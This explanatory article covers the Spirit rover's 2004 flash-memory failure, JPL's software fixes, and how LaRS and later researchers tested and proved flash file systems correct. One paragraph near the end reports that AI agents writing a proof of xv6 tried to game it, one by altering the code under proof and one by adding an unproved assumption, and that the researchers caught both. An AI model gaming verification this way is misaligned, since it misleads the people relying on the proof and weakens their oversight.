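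The team also began deleting data products within 24 hours of their arrival on Earth, instead of 48. This lowered the maximum number of files a directory would hold. The team removed each directory once it was empty, which freed the RAM that its slots had used.

### The April 2004 software update

In April 2004 JPL replaced the flight software on both rovers. It had already planned a possible update before landing, to improve surface operations, and it added changes prompted by Spirit's failure:

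| Problem in January | Change in April |
|---|---|
| Slots of deleted files stayed in the flash directories | The software removes these slots at start-up, before it mounts the flash file system |
| Restarting led back to the same error | After several resets, the software enters crippled mode without a command from Earth |
| Shutdown waited indefinitely for the flash file system to become idle | Shutdown waits only for a limited time |
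| An incomplete shutdown left the electronics on | The hardware alarm clock cuts the power and turns it on again; at night, the rover stays off until sunrise |
| The crippled-mode setting disappeared without power | The team can also use a setting that survives without power |

The new start-up step corrected the directories before the DOS Library read them. The library still kept records of files that programs deleted while the rover was awake, but only until the next start. Since the rover normally slept every night, the records could no longer build up over weeks. The team no longer had to remove empty directories.

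The update did not put a fixed limit on the DOS Library's memory. Setting one would have been simple, but testing how the library behaved at that limit, in all the ways the rover operated, would have been long and complex. The rover had a limited life, and the tests would have significantly delayed an update that also improved driving, science data processing and general reliability. Reeves and Neilson also thought the new operating rules were enough to control the number of files.

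This was a reasonable decision in April 2004. Removing the old slots dealt with the cause of the growth, while a limit would only have changed what happened when memory ran out, and not necessarily for the better. The DOS Library relied on the Mem Library to manage its private memory, and Reeves and Neilson do not list the Mem Library setting that suspended tasks among the April changes. If that setting stayed the same, reaching a fixed limit might have suspended tasks even while the rover had plenty of free RAM.

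However, existing files could still use up the free RAM if enough of them accumulated. Only the 800-kilobyte rule guarded against this, and it depended on people watching the measurements. If they missed the warning, the software could now enter crippled mode by itself.

The argument about the rover's limited life weakened as Spirit outlasted its planned 90 sols. JPL updated the software again in February 2005, mainly to improve driving, so a lack of time in April 2004 did not rule out testing a limit later.

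The changes worked far better than engineers had expected. In early February 2004, they thought they might have to reformat the flash every week or two. More than 2,000 sols later, a status report that Mars Daily (2009) published in November 2009 listed the reformat on Sol 32 as the only one so far. The team was then planning another because of a separate problem, the "amnesia" events of 2009, in which Spirit failed to save data to flash. The cause of these events was still unknown when JPL published *Amnesia-Like Behavior Returns on Spirit*.

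## How JPL built and tested its own flash file systems

As Groce and colleagues explained in 2014, Spirit's failure and other, less public problems convinced JPL's flight software engineers that commercial flash file systems were not ideal for critical missions. Developers had designed them mainly for cameras and home computers, not for spacecraft that must withstand power cuts, sudden reboots and failing hardware. In *New Challenges in Model Checking*, Holzmann, Joshi and Groce found the failures hard to accept because engineers understand the requirements of a file system better than those of most other spacecraft software.

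LaRS began work on its own flash file system in mid-2005. One requirement was fixed memory allocation. The file system could not request more RAM while running, so it could not expand into the rest of the spacecraft's memory as Spirit's DOS Library had.

Fixed allocation also made the software easier to check. LaRS's coding rules required a limit on every loop and banned recursion, in which a function calls itself. These rules let engineers calculate the most memory the file system would ever use and prove that every operation would finish.

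Memory was still a constraint, and by 2007 LaRS expected to redesign the file system to use less RAM on large flash devices. The laboratory eventually tested several systems, including two independently written flash file systems, a file system in RAM, and a simpler module for storing raw data on flash.

### Random tests with simulated faults

JPL normally tested flight software by running hand-written scenarios on hardware as close as possible to the spacecraft's. These tests showed how the software behaved in typical use but rarely exposed unlikely errors, and projects had to compete for the expensive hardware. LaRS instead simulated the flash on ordinary desktop computers, which let it run millions of random operations.

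With random tests, it is hard to know what the correct result should be. LaRS solved this with differential testing, which means running the same operations on two systems and treating any difference as a possible error. The second system was usually a heavily tested Linux file system. In 2007 Groce and colleagues described a loop with these steps:

1. Sometimes schedule a fault in the simulated flash, such as a failed write or a reboot.
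2. Choose a file operation and its parameters at random.
3. Run the operation on the LaRS file system.
4. If a fault occurred, respond to it, for example by mounting the file system again after a reboot.
5. Run the operation on the Linux file system, unless the fault prevented it from taking place.
6. Compare the results and error codes from the two systems.
7. Compare their directories, file names and file sizes, and check the LaRS system for internal errors.

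The test program favored file names that had worked earlier in the same test, sometimes adding one new part to the path, because choosing names purely at random would have wasted most of the tests on files that did not exist. It also kept the names of deleted files in the pool, since file systems often have faults that bring deleted files back.

Reboots needed a special rule because the Linux system did not reboot. An interrupted operation had to either finish or leave no visible trace, so the test program compared the structure of the LaRS file system before and after the reboot. If the structure had changed, the program ran the whole operation on Linux and checked that the two systems matched. Otherwise, it skipped the operation on Linux. The one exception was a write that covered several pages, which could stop partway, so the program wrote to Linux only as many bytes as the LaRS system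 had reported writing.

The simulated flash device usually had 6 blocks of 4 pages, with 168 bytes of data per page, for a total of about 4 kilobytes. The flight hardware had 2,048 blocks of 32 pages, with 4 kilobytes per page. A short test on the simulated device could fill the flash, force garbage collection and run into bad blocks all at once, a combination that might take months to occur on a full-sized device. An even smaller device filled up after a handful of operations. LaRS relied on the common assumption that software that works on a small enough device will also work on larger ones.

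The tests produced failures faster than anyone could study them. In ten hours on 22 February 2006, 610 tests failed, averaging 520 steps each. LaRS shortened them with a program that repeatedly removed steps from a failing test and checked whether it still failed. After grouping the shortened tests by likely cause, the team had 17 to give to the developer, averaging 30 steps each.

Random testing exposed more than 100 faults that could lose data or stop the file system from working. Some destroyed the whole file system, and others lost the contents of a file that the current operation was not using. Almost all occurred only when a reboot came at a precise moment and the data on the flash was arranged in a particular way. Groce and colleagues believed that many of these faults would otherwise have reached the delivered software.

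After about six months, the random tests stopped finding faults. The longest run without a failure exceeded 3.5 billion operations, while LaRS expected a mission to perform no more than 50 million a year. That is at least 70 years' worth of operations, with far more hardware faults than a real mission would face. However, the run consisted of many separate tests that each started with an essentially empty device, so it was not equivalent to one file system operating for 70 years.

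### Model checking

Random testing can repeat the same situations many times and still miss others. Model checking is more systematic because it records the states a program has already reached. LaRS used SPIN, a model checker that grew out of work at Bell Laboratories in the 1980s. SPIN ran the file system's actual C code, and when it came to a state it had already reached, it went back to an earlier state and tried a different operation.

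Rewinding a Linux file system in this way was difficult, so LaRS compared its flash file system with simpler ones in RAM. The team came to prefer SPIN and used it for all its file system testing for Curiosity, the rover that landed on Mars in 2012.

In their 2014 paper, Groce and colleagues compared how many arrangements of page types each method produced on the simulated flash. SPIN reached every arrangement the team knew to be possible. Random testing reached at most 65 percent of them, even after three hours. Random testing could still be better when less than about an hour was available, because it spent no time storing and restoring states.

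SPIN could find errors but could not show that none remained. Week-long runs on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory showed that even a very small flash device had at least trillions of reachable states, after LaRS had reduced the number by treating similar states as the same. Two similar states can lead to different results, and SPIN would explore only one of them, so even a completed search could have missed an error.

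### Constraint solving and proof

LaRS used Splat to look for errors that occur only with very particular inputs. Splat records which branches a program takes, then calculates inputs that would make the program take different ones.

The team first had Splat generate the entire contents of a 504-byte flash device. In 13 days it produced 79,548 versions, none of which the file system could mount. A mount could fail in so many ways that Splat never reached the code that ran after a successful one.

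The team then started with a valid, empty device and had Splat vary only the parameters of three writes and a read. Splat soon found an error that both random testing and SPIN had missed. The code added two numbers and checked that the sum was within the size of the file. If the numbers were large enough, the sum overflowed to a small value, so the check passed and the program ran past the end of a buffer. The other methods had missed the error because the testers had limited them to file positions and sizes that seemed reasonable. LaRS later found the same mistake in other systems.

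Testing and constraint solving look for errors, but a proof can show that there are none of a given kind. LaRS spent about three months trying to prove its file system design correct with ACL2, a program that helps people write and check mathematical proofs. The team proved more than 230 theorems, but these established only partial correctness for one function, which created directories, meaning that the function gives the right result if it finishes.

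One of the main difficulties was proving that a directory could never end up inside itself. The team changed later designs to make such proofs easier, but it never had a proof it could rely on. The proof work also covered the design, not the C code. Groce and colleagues concluded that a full proof was not feasible for them.

### Faults in the tester

Over four months, LaRS also discovered several mistakes in the test software, which had already found important errors in the file system. The mistakes had crept in as the team improved the software and adapted it to new versions. The team noticed them only because developers, testing separately, found basic faults that the test software should have caught.

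As a partial remedy, the team counted how many different paths through the file system's code the tests explored. In ten-minute trials, every faulty version of the test software explored at least 5,000 fewer paths than the standard version. A sudden drop in the count after a change would therefore be a warning, although it would not show what was wrong.

### Would these methods have caught Spirit's fault?

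LaRS did not report an answer to this question, so what follows is an inference from how its methods worked.

With a fixed memory allocation, the file system could not have failed the way it did, but engineers would still have had to test what it did when it reached its limit.

Differential testing against Linux would probably have missed the fault, because the DOS Library created and deleted files correctly until the RAM ran out.

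The tests were also unlikely to use up the RAM. Each began with an essentially empty device, and a device with 4 kilobytes of data could hardly have had enough directory slots to fill the DOS Library's first 256 kilobytes of memory. The DOS Library might not even have run on such a small device, because LaRS had found that the flash file system from an earlier JPL mission would not run on unrealistically small hardware.

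The testers could have exposed the fault by shrinking the available RAM along with the flash, or by checking that memory use fell after they deleted files. But they would first have had to suspect a problem with memory, as some of Spirit's developers had.

The rest of Spirit's failure involved software outside the file system, including the task that could not release its semaphore and the shutdown that waited for it. Curiosity's complete flight software was too large and too fragile for LaRS's automated methods of generating tests, so engineers wrote those tests by hand. LaRS built LogScope, which compared the rover's event logs with written rules, such as one requiring every successful command to report success exactly once. With a rule about shutdown, such a tool could have flagged Spirit's failure to sleep, but only if a test had first exhausted the memory.

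### The challenge to build a verified file system

LaRS also asked other researchers to work on the problem. At a 2005 conference in Zurich, two of its members proposed building a file system that could be proved reliable. Joshi and Holzmann (2007) suggested in *A mini challenge* that this would take two to three years. They offered the project as a first step towards a 15-year "grand challenge" in software verification set by the computer scientist Tony Hoare.

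*The FLASH filestore Mini-Challenge*, a 2007 page from researchers working on the GC6 grand challenge, limited the first version to basic operations on files and directories, leaving out features such as file permissions and links. An operation interrupted by a power cut had to either complete or have no effect, as in LaRS's own tests.

A group at the University of Augsburg in Germany produced one of the main answers, although it took much longer than three years. In *Abstract Specification of the UBIFS File System for Flash Memory* (2009), Schierl, Schellhorn and colleagues cited Spirit's near loss as a reason for the work. They studied about 35,000 lines of code from UBIFS, a Linux flash file system, and wrote a simplified mathematical model of the file system.

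The group then developed its own file system, now called Flashix. *Development of a Verified Flash File System* (Schellhorn, Ernst and colleagues, 2014) describes how the group divided the proof into layers. The top layer specifies what users should see, and each lower layer adds detail, such as how the software stores directories or handles worn blocks. The researchers prove that each layer behaves as the one above requires, so they don't have to prove everything about the finished program at once. They generate program code from the lower layers.

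Their treatment of power cuts shows how such a proof works. The file system keeps its current state in RAM, an older state in flash, and a log of the changes since then. The researchers prove that applying the log to the older state always reproduces the current one:

*state in RAM = recover(state in flash, log)*

If the power fails and the RAM loses its contents, the software can therefore rebuild them.

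Other researchers proved parts of a flash file system that ran in Linux correct. *Specifying a Realistic File System* (2015) presented this system, BilbyFs, which delays writes to improve performance. Its developers proved the correctness of the operation that writes the delayed changes to flash.

More recent work has proved much more than LaRS could. In 2026 Gupta and colleagues published machine-checked proofs for a general model of the solid-state drive software that handles garbage collection and wear levelling. Designers can reuse these proofs for new drives. Each of four case studies required adding between 27 and 3,231 lines to a framework of about 16,500.

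*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves properties of an entire small operating system, xv6, including its file system. AI agents wrote much of the proof, while the researchers planned it and helped design the specifications. The work took 102 days, about as long as LaRS spent on its ACL2 proof. The proof covers the compiled program, not just the design, and shows that the file system remains consistent if the power fails at any moment. However, xv6 stores its files on a simulated disk, so its file system does not have to erase blocks or manage wear.

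The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 during the work. At one point the proof stalled because the file system did not check whether a directory had already been deleted, an error that could crash the whole system. The AI agents also tried to get around difficult steps. One changed the xv6 code to make a proof work, which the researchers caught because the agent could not alter the official code. On another attempt, an agent added an unproved assumption, which they caught because an automatic report listed every assumption behind the final theorem.

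So LaRS's conclusion that a full proof was infeasible reflects the tools and time it had. But even these proofs would not necessarily rule out a failure like Spirit's. The Augsburg specification allows any operation to fail for lack of memory, as long as the failure has no visible effect on the stored files. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also allow xv6 to run out of memory, and they do not prove that it will keep making progress. A file system could meet either specification and still use more and more RAM. To rule that out, its developers would also have to prove a limit on memory use, which LaRS's coding rules made easier.

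### Curiosity's failure on Sol 200

Curiosity carried a flash file system, a RAM file system and a low-level storage module that LaRS had tested with SPIN. LaRS was still testing file systems for the mission in December 2013, more than a year after the landing.

In February 2013, on Sol 200 of Curiosity's mission, a flash memory fault made worse by software errors left the rover unable to shut down, as Spirit had been nine years earlier. Schellhorn and colleagues attribute Curiosity's trouble that year to a file system bug, which they say triggered an automatic switch to safe mode, a precautionary state. They do not say which of the rover's file systems had the bug or mention LaRS, so their account does not establish that JPL's own software was at fault.
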